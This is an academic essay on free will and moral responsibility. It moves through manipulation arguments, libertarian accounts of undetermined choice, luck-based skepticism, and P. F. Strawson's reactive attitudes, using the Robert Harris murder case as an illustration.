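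### The goddess and the zygote

In Mele's zygote argument, published in 2006, a goddess named Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen thirty years later. She works out which zygote would grow into a person who would bring it about, and assembles that zygote atom by atom. She does nothing after that, and the argument involves no neuroscientists who interfere with an existing person.

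In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias discuss a version of the argument in which the event is the theft of money from a lost wallet. They call Diana's creation Manny and compare him with Danny, who also steals the money but was conceived in the usual way in a deterministic universe. The argument has two premises.

1. Because of the way Diana designed him, Manny is not free or responsible when he decides to steal.
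2. Manny and Danny do not differ in any way that matters to freedom or responsibility.
3. Therefore Danny is not free or responsible either.

Pereboom moves through several cases and claims that determinism is the best explanation of our verdicts. Mele makes a single comparison and needs no such explanation. His argument also avoids several of the objections to Case 1, because nobody takes over Manny's thoughts or changes his character, and Manny has a whole childhood in which to make his way of deliberating his own. But these differences also make it much less obvious that Manny is not responsible. McKenna thinks that compatibilists can simply say that he is responsible. Mele does not endorse the argument's conclusion and is agnostic about whether compatibilism is true.

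Deery and Nahmias reject the second premise. On their theory, which Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, explain and criticize, a person is responsible for an action only if his own decision-making is its causal source. The source is the cause with the strongest link to the action. One link is stronger than another if it meets two conditions:

- With circumstances held fixed, changes to the cause predict what happens to the action over a wider range of changes.
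- The link between cause and action holds across a wider range of circumstances.

Danny would have stolen the money whether or not it was raining, but not if a police officer had appeared. Even so, his decision is more strongly linked to the theft than any event in the distant past is, because slightly different circumstances would usually have stopped such an event from leading to the theft. An officer would also have deterred Manny. But Diana intends to ensure that the theft happens, and would have designed the zygote differently if she had foreseen an officer. Her decision is therefore more strongly linked to the theft than Manny's is, which makes her its source rather than him.

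Tierney and Glick object that the two conditions can identify different people as the source. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on Thursday. The assassin's decision predicts more about the murder, because he could have chosen another method or day. But the boss's decision leads to the murder in a wider range of circumstances, because his payment gives the assassin a reason to keep going if something goes wrong. If the second condition takes priority, the boss is the source and the assassin is not responsible for a murder he planned and carried out. If it doesn't, Deery and Nahmias lose their main reason for saying that Diana, not Manny, is the source of the theft.

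Their theory also leads to a different conclusion if we replace Diana with a machine that has no goals. The machine would not have adjusted its work to allow for a police officer, so it would not be the source of the theft. Deery and Nahmias accept that Manny could then be responsible. Pereboom would disagree, and the theory gives him no independent reason to change his mind.

Deery and Nahmias also argue that Diana could not exist in a universe like ours. Nothing travels faster than light, so when she makes the zygote she can't know about distant events that will affect Manny later. For example, someone who sets up a line of dominoes to light a sign 500 seconds later can't know that a solar flare has just left the sun and will disable the switch before the last domino falls. Determinism therefore doesn't imply that anyone could predict everything. But a defender of the thought experiment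 can answer that Diana doesn't need to be certain. If she made a good guess and Manny turned out as she hoped, our judgment of him would probably be the same. This limit on prediction also matters much less in the new Case 1, where the neuroscientists act just before Plum begins to reason.

### Starting from the ordinary case

McKenna doubts that soft-line replies can succeed for long, because incompatibilists can keep changing the story until the manipulated person meets whatever condition the compatibilist proposes. He therefore accepts that the four cases are alike, but starts from Case 4 instead of Case 1. Plum in Case 4 can feel guilt, resentment and pride, has grown up like other people, and knows what he is doing. Someone undecided about determinism should at least think that he might be responsible. If the cases are alike, she should think the same about Case 3, then Case 2 and finally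 Case 1. McKenna concludes only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1, which is enough to cast doubt on Pereboom's starting point.

Pereboom answers that if she thinks nothing could ever settle the question, she will be uncertain about every case back to Case 1, but that a reasonable person would still be looking for evidence. A case in which her judgment is clearer could provide it. If Plum clearly isn't responsible in Case 1, she should conclude that he isn't responsible in Case 4 either.

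McKenna accepts that she should be open to evidence, and even that Case 1 should move her somewhat toward incompatibilism, but he thinks other cases should move her back. In one, a woman named Ann spent her early childhood watching a parent go through chemotherapy, when the treatment was still brutal, and die slowly. She came to believe that life should not be wasted, and has lived accordingly. Ann didn't choose what shaped her, but she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people would agree. Pereboom admits that judgments like this count against his view, but replies that we can celebrate what Ann has made of her life without saying she deserves praise for it.

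McKenna also thinks that our judgments about people like Ann are more reliable than those about Plum, because we learned to use the concept of responsibility in a world without mind-controlling neuroscientists. This is a good reason to be cautious about Case 1 but a weaker one for Case 3, since people in the real world do grow up in violent families and communities, and many of us hesitate to blame them fully. McKenna mentions Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys after a childhood of extreme abuse, and suggests that incompatibilists would do better to argue from real cases like his.

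### What ordinary readers make of manipulation

Both sides appeal to how an undecided person would judge Plum, and psychologists and philosophers have tested this. In 2013, Adam Feltz reported two experiments in which people's answers to Pereboom's cases did not follow the pattern Pereboom predicted.

Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo ran seven experiments, published in 2017, to find out which features of manipulation affect judgments of responsibility. The first confirmed that people hold someone less responsible when another person has manipulated him. The others varied the kind of manipulation, and judgments of responsibility fell the most when the manipulation bypassed the person's own mental states. This supports Demetriou's suggestion that we excuse Plum in the original Case 1 because his own thoughts no longer control what he does. Chandra Sripada had found in 2012 that people call a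 manipulated man unfree largely because they think he was misled or that his action doesn't reflect who he really is. Compatibilists can accept both as excuses.

In experiments published in 2014, Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw found that people blamed a wrongdoer less if someone else had meant to make him do what he did than if that person had caused it unintentionally. Deery and Nahmias would expect this, and it suggests that part of our reaction to Plum is a reaction to the neuroscientists.

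Gunnar Björnsson found evidence for Pereboom's view. In a study of 416 people, he described a man who gradually became more selfish because of an infection but could still reason and control himself. When the story led people to see his action as depending on the infection, they judged him to have about as little freedom and responsibility as a man someone had deliberately indoctrinated. Nobody planned the infection, so another person's intentions can't fully explain these judgments. But people may excuse him because an infection is an abnormal cause that changes a person from outside. The result doesn't show that they would excuse someone whose character came from an ordinary childhood.

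### Which premise the two sides dispute

Soft-line and hard-line compatibilists disagree less than they seem to. Demetriou thinks the hard line is often right when manipulators create a person and then leave him alone. Deery and Nahmias take the hard line when the manipulator has no intentions. If nobody takes over Plum's mind or plans what he will do, nearly all of these compatibilists accept that his situation is like ordinary determinism and say that he can be responsible. The dispute is then mainly about the other premise, that a person like Manny is not responsible.

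This premise will seem obvious to someone who already believes that people must be the ultimate source of their actions. But an incompatibilist can't use that belief to support the premise, because it is what the argument is supposed to establish. Pereboom therefore has to rely on our judgment of each case. That judgment is strong when neuroscientists produce Plum's every thought, and much weaker when Diana makes a zygote and leaves Manny to live his life. The argument gives us some reason to doubt compatibilism but doesn't refute it.

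Compatibilists who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer should feel this doubt most. They must either explain why Danny is different from Manny or accept that Manny ought to suffer for the theft, even if his suffering does no good and Diana arranged thirty years earlier for him to commit it.

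## Would indeterminism make free will possible?

Diana could arrange Manny's theft thirty years ahead only because he lived in a deterministic universe. Libertarians think some of our choices are not determined. But an undetermined choice might be an accident, and nobody deserves blame for an accident. Libertarians therefore have to explain how a choice can be undetermined and still under the person's control.

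### Reasons that cause a choice without determining it

Event-causal libertarians keep most of the compatibilist account, on which a person's own reasons are among the causes of a free action. They add that these reasons must not make the action inevitable. If atoms decay by chance, for example, a lump of radium can cause a Geiger counter to click without making the click inevitable. On this view, Martin's debts and pride caused him to type his grandmother's PIN, but until he decided, there was a real chance that his affection for her would cause him to walk away.

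The chance could also come before the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a version by Mele in which chance affects only which beliefs come to mind while a person deliberates. It might be undetermined whether Martin thinks of his brother, while his final judgment determines what he decides. He loses little control this way, since nobody chooses which thoughts occur to him. But by a rule like van Inwagen's Beta, Martin has no choice about his decision, because he has no choice about which thoughts occur to him or what they lead to. Most event-causal libertarians therefore locate the chance in the choice itself.

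### Kane's businesswoman

In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) defines free will as the power to be the ultimate creator and sustainer of one's own ends. If a person's character fully explains what he does, he is ultimately responsible only if he helped to form that character through earlier undetermined choices, which Kane calls self-forming actions. Most free acts can be determined. A woman too honest to keep a lost wallet can return it of her own free will, provided that undetermined choices helped to make her honest. Kane therefore agrees with Frankfurt that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided, but he does not think this holds for self-forming actions.

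Kane's main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and get help because she thinks it is right, but she also wants to go on because she is ambitious. Kane suggests that this conflict creates chaos in her brain, which makes it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in her neurons. One network of neurons carries her moral reasons and another carries her ambitious ones. Each network produces noise that hinders the other, and she decides when one of them reaches a threshold. She is therefore making two efforts at once. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts.

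Kane argues that chance does not excuse people who succeed at what they attempt. In his example, a husband swings his arm at his wife's glass table, and undetermined events in his nerves make it uncertain whether he will hit it hard enough to break it. If the table breaks, he can't say, "Chance did it, not me." Likewise, three assassins with 50, 80 and 100 percent chances of hitting their targets are equally guilty if they all succeed.

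One can doubt that anyone tries to make two incompatible choices at once, or that doing so would be rational. Kane answers that the brain handles many tasks in parallel and that people in such conflicts really are of two minds. A more serious difficulty is that Kane has to explain why the businesswoman's efforts are free. The husband is to blame because he freely tried to break the table, so her efforts must be free too. Kane says that her earlier free choices shaped them, but this can't be true of the first self-forming choices of her childhood. He also says that she endorses whichever choice results, but endorsing a choice afterwards can't give her control over making it.

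Another difference is that the noise can only frustrate the husband's single aim, whereas it helps determine which of the businesswoman's two aims succeeds.

### Replaying a choice

Van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, illustrated this worry in 2000 with the case of Alice, who must either lie or tell the truth. Suppose her choice is undetermined, and God repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before it and lets events run on. Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes the passage in which, after 1,001 replays, Alice has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Anyone watching would conclude that the next result was a matter of chance. If so, her original choice was a matter of chance too, because it was just like the others. Van Inwagen still believes that people have free will, but calls it a mystery.

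Mark Balaguer answers with the example of Ralph, who is torn between staying in Mayberry and moving to New York. If God replayed his decision a hundred times, Ralph would choose each option about fifty times. But in every replay Ralph is the one who chooses, consciously and for his own reasons. Balaguer thinks a person who is torn can't have more control than that.

This shows that the decision belongs to Ralph and is not a spasm. But a compatibilist could say the same of a determined decision, so it doesn't show that Ralph controls which way an undetermined decision goes.

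The replays may not be a fair test either. Pruss (2022) lists three patterns they could produce: the share of each choice settles between 0 and 1, the same choice occurs every time, or the share never settles. If Alice lied every time, we would suspect that something determined her to lie. If the share of lies never settled, she would seem no more in control than if it stayed near half. Since no pattern would look like free will, a split of 493 to 508 can't by itself be evidence against it. A libertarian still has to explain what Alice's control consists in.

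### Two people alike until they choose

Mele raises the problem without replays, by comparing Martin with his counterpart in another possible world. That world has the same laws and exactly the same past, but the counterpart walks away from the cash machine. Nothing about either man before the choice explains why Martin stole and his counterpart didn't. If the difference is just luck, it seems unfair to blame Martin.

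Kane once replied that the men's efforts can't be exactly the same if they are indeterminate, like the position of a particle. But the question remains even if the two men are as alike as indeterminacy allows.

Christopher Franklin thinks that each man's reasons explain his choice. Martin's desire for money made stealing more likely and caused him to steal, while his counterpart's love for his grandmother made leaving more likely and caused him to leave. This is a good reason to deny that either choice was random in the way a twitch is. But both men had both motives equally strongly. The desire for money can explain why Martin might steal, but not why he stole when someone who wanted the money just as much did not.

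Mele suggests that responsibility could build up over a lifetime. People's earlier choices affect the chances of their later ones, so Martin may be partly responsible for how likely he was to steal. The earliest choices are those of young children, who have very little responsibility. If a small boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, it is hard to believe he deserves no credit just because he might have snatched it.

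Most people would probably give the boy some credit, but they might do so because he understood that snatching was wrong. A compatibilist would accept that as a reason for credit even if his choice was determined. And if chance leaves him with no responsibility, rather than a little, there is none to accumulate.

Kane, Franklin and Laura Ekstrom also argue that indeterminism adds to a person's control by giving him a real opportunity to do otherwise. Pereboom used to object that making the causes of an action indeterministic could never add control. Franklin persuaded him to drop that objection, but not his main one, that the person cannot settle which opportunity he takes.

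### The disappearing agent

Pereboom's *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection* considers a decision in which a woman's moral reasons favor one option, her self-interest favors the other, and the two are equally strong. On the event-causal view, only events cause her decision, and the relevant events are her having these desires and beliefs. They make each option equally likely, so they don't settle which one she chooses. By "settle", Pereboom means determine which option occurs and make the difference between them. Since nothing else causes the decision, nothing about her settles it. Pereboom thinks the problem also arises when one set of reasons is stronger but she could still act on the weaker set.

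Mele replies that people, not events, make decisions, just as Sam sinks a free throw rather than his intentions and skills sinking it. Ekstrom similarly says that a woman settles what to do by exercising her will for reasons. Pereboom accepts this way of talking, but points out that event-causal libertarians must explain why it is true by citing events involving the person, and those events left open what the person would decide.

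Franklin and Ekstrom have also tried to find a mental state that could fill the person's role in a decision. Franklin develops David Velleman's idea that a desire to act on the best reasons does what we credit the agent with doing. Ekstrom appeals to preferences that a person has formed by reflecting without coercion. Either could help when the reasons are unequal. But if the businesswoman's reasons are tied, a desire to act on the best reasons favors neither option, and her considered preferences may be tied as well.

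Clarke's *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”* gives a simpler answer, that a person settles the matter by deciding. Nothing settled it beforehand, and nothing is left to settle once she has decided. Pereboom objects that settling is a kind of control, that event-causal libertarians take control to be causal, and that a decision doesn't cause itself. Clarke answers that event-causal libertarians can treat a decision as the person's causing an intention in herself, and can still explain that causing by events. If Pereboom insists that such an explanation rules out settling, he assumes what he needs to prove. Mele (2024), in *On a Disappearing Agent Argument*, also criticizes Pereboom's notion of settling.

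I don't count this as a win for libertarians, and neither does Clarke. Even if Martin settles the matter by deciding to steal, and his counterpart by deciding to leave, we can still ask whether the difference between them is luck.

### People as causes

Agent-causal libertarians hold that a person causes his free decisions, and that this is not just a matter of events inside him causing them. Most philosophers think "the wrecking ball knocked down the wall" is shorthand for saying that the ball's movement caused the wall to fall. Agent-causalists deny that "Martin decided" is similar shorthand for saying that events inside Martin caused his decision.

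Timothy O'Connor thinks that a person makes a free decision by causing himself to have an intention. On his view, a desire explains the decision if the person already had the desire and the intention is to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a desire doesn't seem to explain a decision it did nothing to bring about. Clarke has worked out a version that avoids this objection, though he doesn't endorse it. Suppose Leo is considering whether to lie. On Clarke's version, his reasons for telling the truth might cause him to tell it, and his reasons for lying might cause him to lie, but neither decision can occur unless Leo himself also causes it.

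Leo also has a counterpart who lies after exactly the same past. Pereboom doesn't think this is a problem. The two men differ in how they exercise their power to cause a decision, and he holds that exercising this power is the control we were looking for. Clarke replies that we can ask whether it is luck that Leo exercises it one way and his counterpart another. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame extend the replay argument in the same way. If it is random which brain event an agent like Leo, in Alice's place, would cause on replay 5,087, it was random the first time. Agent-causalists can insist that causing something oneself is never random, but they have no further explanation of why it isn't.

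Some philosophers, including O'Connor, now hold that all causes are ultimately things, not events. On this view, people are less of an exception in nature. But an electron could then also be an undetermined cause of what it does. Nobody blames electrons, so responsibility must depend on something more, such as acting for a purpose.

Pereboom thinks agent causation could give us free will, but that physics makes it very unlikely that we are agent causes. Suppose the laws of physics assign a probability of 0.32 to a brain event that is part of a certain kind of action. In 10,000 cases, we should expect about 3,200 of these actions. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.32 × 0.68), or about 47, so the total should fall between roughly 3,107 and 3,293 about 95 percent of the time. If people settle whether they act, and the laws don't govern how they do it, Pereboom thinks it would be a wild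 coincidence for the totals to keep falling in that range. If the laws were deterministic, people's free choices would have to match them every time.

Clarke denies that agent causation must be exempt from the laws of nature. A law might, for example, give a person a 0.32 chance of causing a particular action. Pereboom worries that a person whose causal power only follows the physical probabilities doesn't settle anything independently of them.

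An agent-causalist could also point out that the number of weddings in a country changes little from year to year, although each couple decides for itself. If the probability of 0.32 reflects the strength of people's reasons, a steady rate is less surprising. But then agent causation would make no observable difference. If it shifted the rates, physicists could in principle detect the shift. Nobody has found one, but nobody has calculated the physical probability of a human decision either.

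### Does chance in the brain reach decisions?

Both kinds of libertarian need chance to occur in or just before some decisions. Physicists have not settled whether anything happens by chance, and even if some particles behave randomly, their effects might cancel out in something as large as a brain.

Neurons are noisy. The channels in their membranes open and close irregularly, and a signal that reaches a synapse often fails to release any transmitter. But neurons can also be reliable. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly gave neurons from rat cortex the same electrical input. With a constant current, the timing of the spikes varied from run to run. With a fluctuating current, which is more like a neuron's natural input, the spikes came at the same times in each run, to within about a millisecond.

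Small disturbances can also spread. Michael London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex produces about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information in average firing rates, since this much noise would swamp precisely timed patterns. The result helps Kane by showing that tiny events can have large effects, but averaging can also keep such events from changing what an animal does. In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht showed that stimulating a single neuron could sometimes lead a trained rat to report a sensation, but this doesn't show that one neuron could change a decision like the businesswoman's about the assault.

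Neither these experiments nor the accumulator model shows that the noise is undetermined. Researchers can't check this directly, because they would have to put a brain into exactly the same state twice, as God does in van Inwagen's story.

In *Free Agents* (2023), the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell makes the most developed recent case that noise matters to free will. He argues that physical events at the smallest scale are not fully determined, which leaves room for the organization of a whole living thing to influence what happens. Evolution has produced animals that act for their own reasons, and their nervous systems use noise, for instance to break deadlocks or try something new. Following William James, Mitchell suggests that possible actions come to mind partly at random and that we then select among them based on our goals.

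This resembles Mele's proposal about deliberation and, as a defense of libertarian free will, has the same weakness. If Martin's goals determine which option he selects, incompatibilists will ask where the goals came from. If his goals don't determine it, his selection faces the luck objection. Mitchell replies that it makes no sense to want freedom from all prior causes, because someone without a past would have no self to act from. Many compatibilists would agree. Mitchell's book makes a good argument that people, and not just their neurons, do things for reasons, but it doesn't show that they deserve to suffer for what they do.

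Henry Potter and Mitchell continued this work in *Beyond Mechanism* (2025), where they argue that neuroscientists should include an animal's history, and the meaning its neural activity has for it, among the causes of its behavior. Their proposal is about how to explain behavior. It includes no new measurement of chance in decisions, and we still don't know whether any decision is undetermined.

Van Inwagen argues that we have good reason to believe in free will, and in the indeterminism it needs, without waiting for such evidence. People are clearly responsible for some of what they do, he says, and responsibility requires free will. But if responsibility depends on an unverified fact about the brain, we could just as well conclude that we don't know whether anyone is responsible.

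### Arguments that apply whether or not determinism is true

Galen Strawson argues that true responsibility is impossible in any universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out his Basic Argument, which we apply to Martin below.

1. When Martin acts for a reason, what he does depends on what he is like mentally.
2. To be truly responsible for what he does, he must therefore be truly responsible for what he is like, at least in some respects.
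3. To be responsible for that, he must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. He could have made that choice only in light of values and preferences he already had.
5. He must then be responsible for those as well, so he must have chosen them in light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.

Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible. Chance doesn't help, because a random change in Martin's values would not be one he had chosen.

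By "true" responsibility, Strawson means the kind that could make it just to send someone to hell forever. That standard is very high, and Martin might deserve a reproach without deserving hell. Kane tries to stop the regress with self-forming actions. The businesswoman doesn't need to have chosen her values beforehand, because she already has two competing sets and makes one prevail by choosing. This works only if Kane can answer the luck objection. Clarke and Mele instead question step 2, suggesting that an action could be up to Martin even if nothing about his mental makeup is. Strawson's defenders find this hard to believe when nothing that contributed to the action was up to Martin.

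Neil Levy reaches a similar conclusion by considering two kinds of luck together. Constitutive luck is luck in the traits people have but did not control, such as Martin's impulsiveness. Present luck is luck around the time they act, such as a passing mood, a distraction, or a thought that happens to occur to them. Levy holds that every morally significant act involves at least one kind, and that either kind takes away responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make their way of reasoning their own as they grow up. Levy answers that "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck", because how well people do this depends on the traits they started with and on what happened to them along the way.

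Levy's definition of luck causes a problem for him because a trait can count as a matter of luck by varying among comparable people. If everyone were as impulsive as Martin, his impulsiveness would not be luck in this sense, but he would have no more control over it. The threat to Martin's responsibility is therefore his lack of control, and Levy, like Strawson, needs the principle that nobody deserves blame for an act that results entirely from factors beyond their control.

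In *More Work for Hard Incompatibilism*, Sommers (2009) points out that skeptics support this principle by appealing to intuition, but that the belief that people sometimes deserve blame is also very intuitive. Sommers is a skeptic himself, but he thinks it would be arbitrary to keep the principle and drop the belief without further argument. He proposes asking which is harder to give up, which fits better with our other beliefs, which we can explain without assuming it is true, and which is more useful in practice.

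## Can responsibility rest on human attitudes, whatever the metaphysics?

If we ask, as Sommers proposes, which is harder to give up, the answer may well be the belief that people are sometimes responsible. P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that people could not stop holding one another responsible, and that this practice doesn't require them to know whether determinism is true. His son, Galen Strawson, disagreed with him about this.

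### The optimist and the pessimist

Strawson imagines a dispute between an optimist and a pessimist about determinism. The optimist thinks that blame and punishment would be justified even if determinism were true, because they make people behave better. They usually have this effect only on people who act freely, which for the optimist means knowing what they are doing and not being forced by anyone. The pessimist agrees that this freedom exists and is compatible with determinism, but asks why it should justify blame. A punishment can deter thieves without being what a particular thief deserves. The pessimist thinks that desert requires a further kind of freedom, which determinism rules out.

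Strawson agrees with the pessimist that the optimist has left out something vital, namely how people ordinarily respond to one another, but he thinks we can include it without assuming that determinism is false. He says he doesn't know exactly what the thesis of determinism is. His argument requires only that, if it is true, it applies to all behavior.

### Responses to good and ill will

If someone treads on my hand out of contempt, it may hurt no more than if he did it by accident while trying to help me, but I will resent it much more. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings and similar responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions "reactive attitudes". We demand some goodwill from one another, and Strawson thinks that making this demand is the same thing as being prone to these attitudes.

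Suppose Ruth resents Ines for revealing Ruth's secret. A colleague who hears about it may feel indignation on Ruth's behalf, and Ines may feel guilty. According to Pamela Hieronymi's book *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), in each of these attitudes x reacts to what x believes about y's will toward z. In resentment, x and z are the same person, in guilt x and y are, and in indignation all three are different. Strawson thinks these attitudes are connected. A man who resented every slight to himself but never felt indignation for anyone else would be a "moral solipsist", and Strawson doubts that such a person is possible.

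Ruth might drop her resentment for two kinds of reason. The first is what philosophers call an excuse. She might learn, for example, that Ines thought the manager already knew about the psychiatrist. In that case Ines showed no ill will, and Ruth can go on expecting goodwill from her as before. "He was pushed" and "It was the only way" are also excuses.

Or Ruth might learn that Ines was suffering from a severe delusion. Ines may have meant to do harm, but she was not capable of an ordinary adult relationship at the time. Philosophers call this an exemption, and it also covers young children. Strawson includes people who were briefly "not themselves" under great strain.

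When we exempt someone, we tend to adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude. We think about how to manage, treat, train or avoid the person. We can still feel fear, pity or some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or the love that two adults feel for each other. Strawson writes of someone we see only in this way that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". We can also take this attitude toward ordinary adults for a while, to plan a policy, satisfy our curiosity or get relief from a difficult relationship.

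The pessimist therefore worries that determinism would require us to take the objective attitude toward everyone, all the time. Strawson replies that determinism would give nobody an excuse or an exemption, that we could not live that way, and that it would not be rational to try.

### Does determinism excuse anyone?

Excuses show that a person meant no harm. If everyone always had an excuse, goodwill would be universal, but determinism doesn't imply that. Exemptions are for people who are abnormal or immature, and Strawson says that not everyone can be abnormal.

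He also points out that when we exempt people from responsibility, we don't do so because we think their behavior is determined. We gradually come to treat children as responsible as they grow up, but nobody thinks their behavior becomes less determined. A psychoanalyst may restore a patient's freedom by helping him act on purposes he is aware of, and this doesn't make the patient's behavior less determined either.

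Strawson is probably right about how excuses and exemptions usually work. But Rajendra Prasad found a gap in his argument, and De Mesel's *Taking the Straight Path* (2022) brought it to wider attention. Strawson's reasoning seems to be as follows.

1. If an excuse or exemption applies, a reactive attitude is out of place.
2. Determinism doesn't imply that an excuse or exemption always applies.
3. Therefore determinism doesn't make reactive attitudes out of place.

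Strawson's argument is invalid, because determinism could make the attitudes inappropriate without giving anyone one of the familiar excuses. We could repair the argument by adding that only the familiar excuses and exemptions can make the attitudes inappropriate. But then we would be assuming that determinism can't, which is what Strawson was trying to prove. In 1995 Strawson accepted the criticism and called his argument "either invalid or question-begging".

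He then defended compatibilism directly. He granted that a responsible person must have been able to do otherwise, but thought this meant only that nobody compelled the person, who had the means and opportunity to act differently. He thought the person should also know what he is doing, be aware of other possibilities, and choose according to his own beliefs and preferences. Strawson had argued earlier that "he could have helped" denies only certain kinds of obstacle, such as a lack of strength or money. If we hear that it wasn't in a man's nature to help, we are likely to think worse of him.

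This is a reasonable account of everyday speech, but it draws Strawson into the debate he hoped to make unnecessary. Professor Plum seems to meet all these conditions, at least in the cases where neuroscientists only shape his character early in life, so Strawson has to explain why Plum is responsible, just as Fischer and Ravizza do.

### A society of drunks

Hieronymi defends the original argument. She notes that Strawson twice accuses his opponent of a contradiction, and explains this by taking "abnormal" to mean statistically unusual. Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, asks us to imagine that everyone naturally had the memory and self-control of someone fairly drunk. We would expect less of one another instead of constantly making allowances, and outbursts that now seem rude would be unremarkable. On this view, nothing that is true of everyone could be a reason to exempt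 everyone, because our demands would adjust to it.

Hieronymi explains well why people would go on making demands of each other whatever physicists discovered, but it is less clear that she can answer a skeptic about desert. Suppose everyone's memory became very poor. We would stop resenting friends who forgot our birthdays. We should also stop imprisoning people on the word of one witness, even if her memory was normal by the new standard. A limitation that everyone shares can change what we expect of people and still leave them without something that a serious penalty requires.

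The statistical reading also raises the question of who counts as normal. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) finds in Strawson's exemptions the assumption that neurotypical adults are the only responsible people, or the standard example of them, and challenges it. Being unusual doesn't by itself make someone unfit for relationships, and exempting a person who can take part in them excludes her from them. Hieronymi now calls the word "exemption" misleading and sometimes dangerous. Neither side of this dispute over whom we should hold responsible needs to settle whether determinism is true.

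### Robert Harris

Gary Watson tested Strawson's theory in 1987 against the case of Robert Harris, the murderer McKenna also mentions. Robert H. Wallace retells the case in *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil* (2019). Harris and his brother took a car from two 16-year-old friends to use in a bank robbery. Harris promised them money, and one of them wished him luck. As they walked away, he shot one in the back, then chased the other down a hill and killed him too. Fifteen minutes later he was eating one boy's lunch and mocking his brother for feeling too sick to join him. The other prisoners on death row disliked Harris so much that they planned a party for his execution.

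Harris plainly has no excuse, since he meant to kill. To decide whether he is exempt, we need to know what exempts anyone. Watson suggests that resentment and indignation are ways of addressing someone, so they make sense only if that person can understand them. Harris met moral criticism with contempt, so there seems to be no point in addressing him. But this would mean that his extreme wickedness exempts him from responsibility, which is absurd.

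McKenna replies that Harris could not have mocked moral demands without understanding them, and that he had the capacity to take part in moral life but refused. Robert Wallace agrees that Harris is blameworthy, but thinks we can reasonably give up trying to reach him. He compares this to children who stop playing baseball with a boy who keeps cheating. They no longer expect their complaints to change him, but they haven't decided that his cheating was all right.

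Harris's childhood is a bigger problem for Strawson's view. He was born prematurely after his father kicked his mother in the stomach. His father beat him, and his mother came to hate him and kicked him away when he wanted affection. His sister remembered him as the most sensitive of the children, a boy who cried when Bambi's mother died. At 14 he went to a youth detention center for stealing a car. He was raped several times there and twice attempted suicide.

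Most people who learn about Harris's childhood still feel horror at the murders, but they also pity him and feel less entitled to judge him. Watson adds the disturbing thought that "I too am a potential evildoer." As Holton observes in his lecture notes *Free Will XI*, Watson's idea about address doesn't explain this change. Whether Harris can understand our criticism depends on what he is like now, and we knew that before we heard about his childhood.

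An incompatibilist can say that we blame Harris less once we see what caused him to become a murderer. Watson objects that we don't stop blaming him altogether, and that we think "No wonder!" rather than "It had to be!" Holton asks whether incompatibilists could make their point about causes without mentioning inevitability. They could, by appealing to sourcehood. Someone might doubt that Harris was the source of his cruelty even if a few people with similar childhoods turned out kind.

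Strawson himself says we tend to take the objective attitude toward someone who was "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances". He doesn't explain why. If the reason is that abuse damages people's ability to respond to moral reasons, it doesn't exempt someone like Martin, whose abilities are intact. If the reason is that people don't choose their formative circumstances, it exempts everyone.

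We could separate these explanations by comparing Harris with a man who committed the same murders and had the same abilities, but came from a loving family. Many people would probably still feel differently about Harris. That would suggest that his history matters in its own right, though they might only be feeling sorry for him because he suffered terribly as a child. McKenna thinks we can pity Harris and still recognize that indignation is appropriate.

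### When is it fair to blame?

In 1994, R. Jay Wallace tried to explain why excuses and exemptions work by asking when it is fair to hold a person to a moral demand. People with an excuse have not really chosen to violate the demand. People who are exempt lack what he calls the powers of reflective self-control, the abilities to grasp moral reasons and govern their conduct by them. Determinism doesn't imply that everyone's violations are unintentional or that everyone lacks these powers. On his account, an incompatibilist who says that determinism excuses everyone has misunderstood why we excuse anyone. Whether it is fair to blame Harris depends on how far his childhood left him without these powers.

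Wallace's answer is better than Strawson's because he explains the excuses instead of just listing them. Pereboom replies that the explanation is incomplete, because Plum has the powers Wallace describes and blaming him still seems unfair. People have never had to deal with programmed murderers, so it isn't surprising that everyday excuses don't cover them. Compatibilists who think Plum can be responsible will not accept this reply.

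Fairness may also not be enough to establish basic desert. McKenna reads Wallace's account as doing without basic desert, though Dana Nelkin disagrees. If McKenna is right, a skeptic could agree that it is fair to demand honesty from Martin and to criticize him for stealing, but deny that he deserves to suffer.

### Could people stop?

Strawson's reply that we could not give up the reactive attitudes doesn't depend on his account of excuses. He thinks it is "practically inconceivable" that a theory could lead us to treat everyone objectively all the time, because we would then have no ordinary relationships.

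Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the attitudes are justified. Heyndels, in *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, quotes Watson's response: "So what if it's true?" A man may be unable to stop fearing spiders he knows are harmless. In 1986 Galen Strawson argued that resentment seems to include the thought that the wrongdoer is truly responsible, so if nobody is, resentment, like the man's fear, is natural but mistaken. His father wanted to protect the attitudes from metaphysics, but Galen Strawson thinks incompatibilism arises from the attitudes themselves.

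Sommers doubts that we are so firmly committed. We all suspend resentment sometimes, and he thinks a person can suspend it far more widely without becoming cold. In a dissertation chapter on living as a skeptic, he writes that one can accept skepticism with "excitement, curiosity, optimism, and good humor". Shariff's experiment with the Crick passage also suggests that a theory can make people less punitive.

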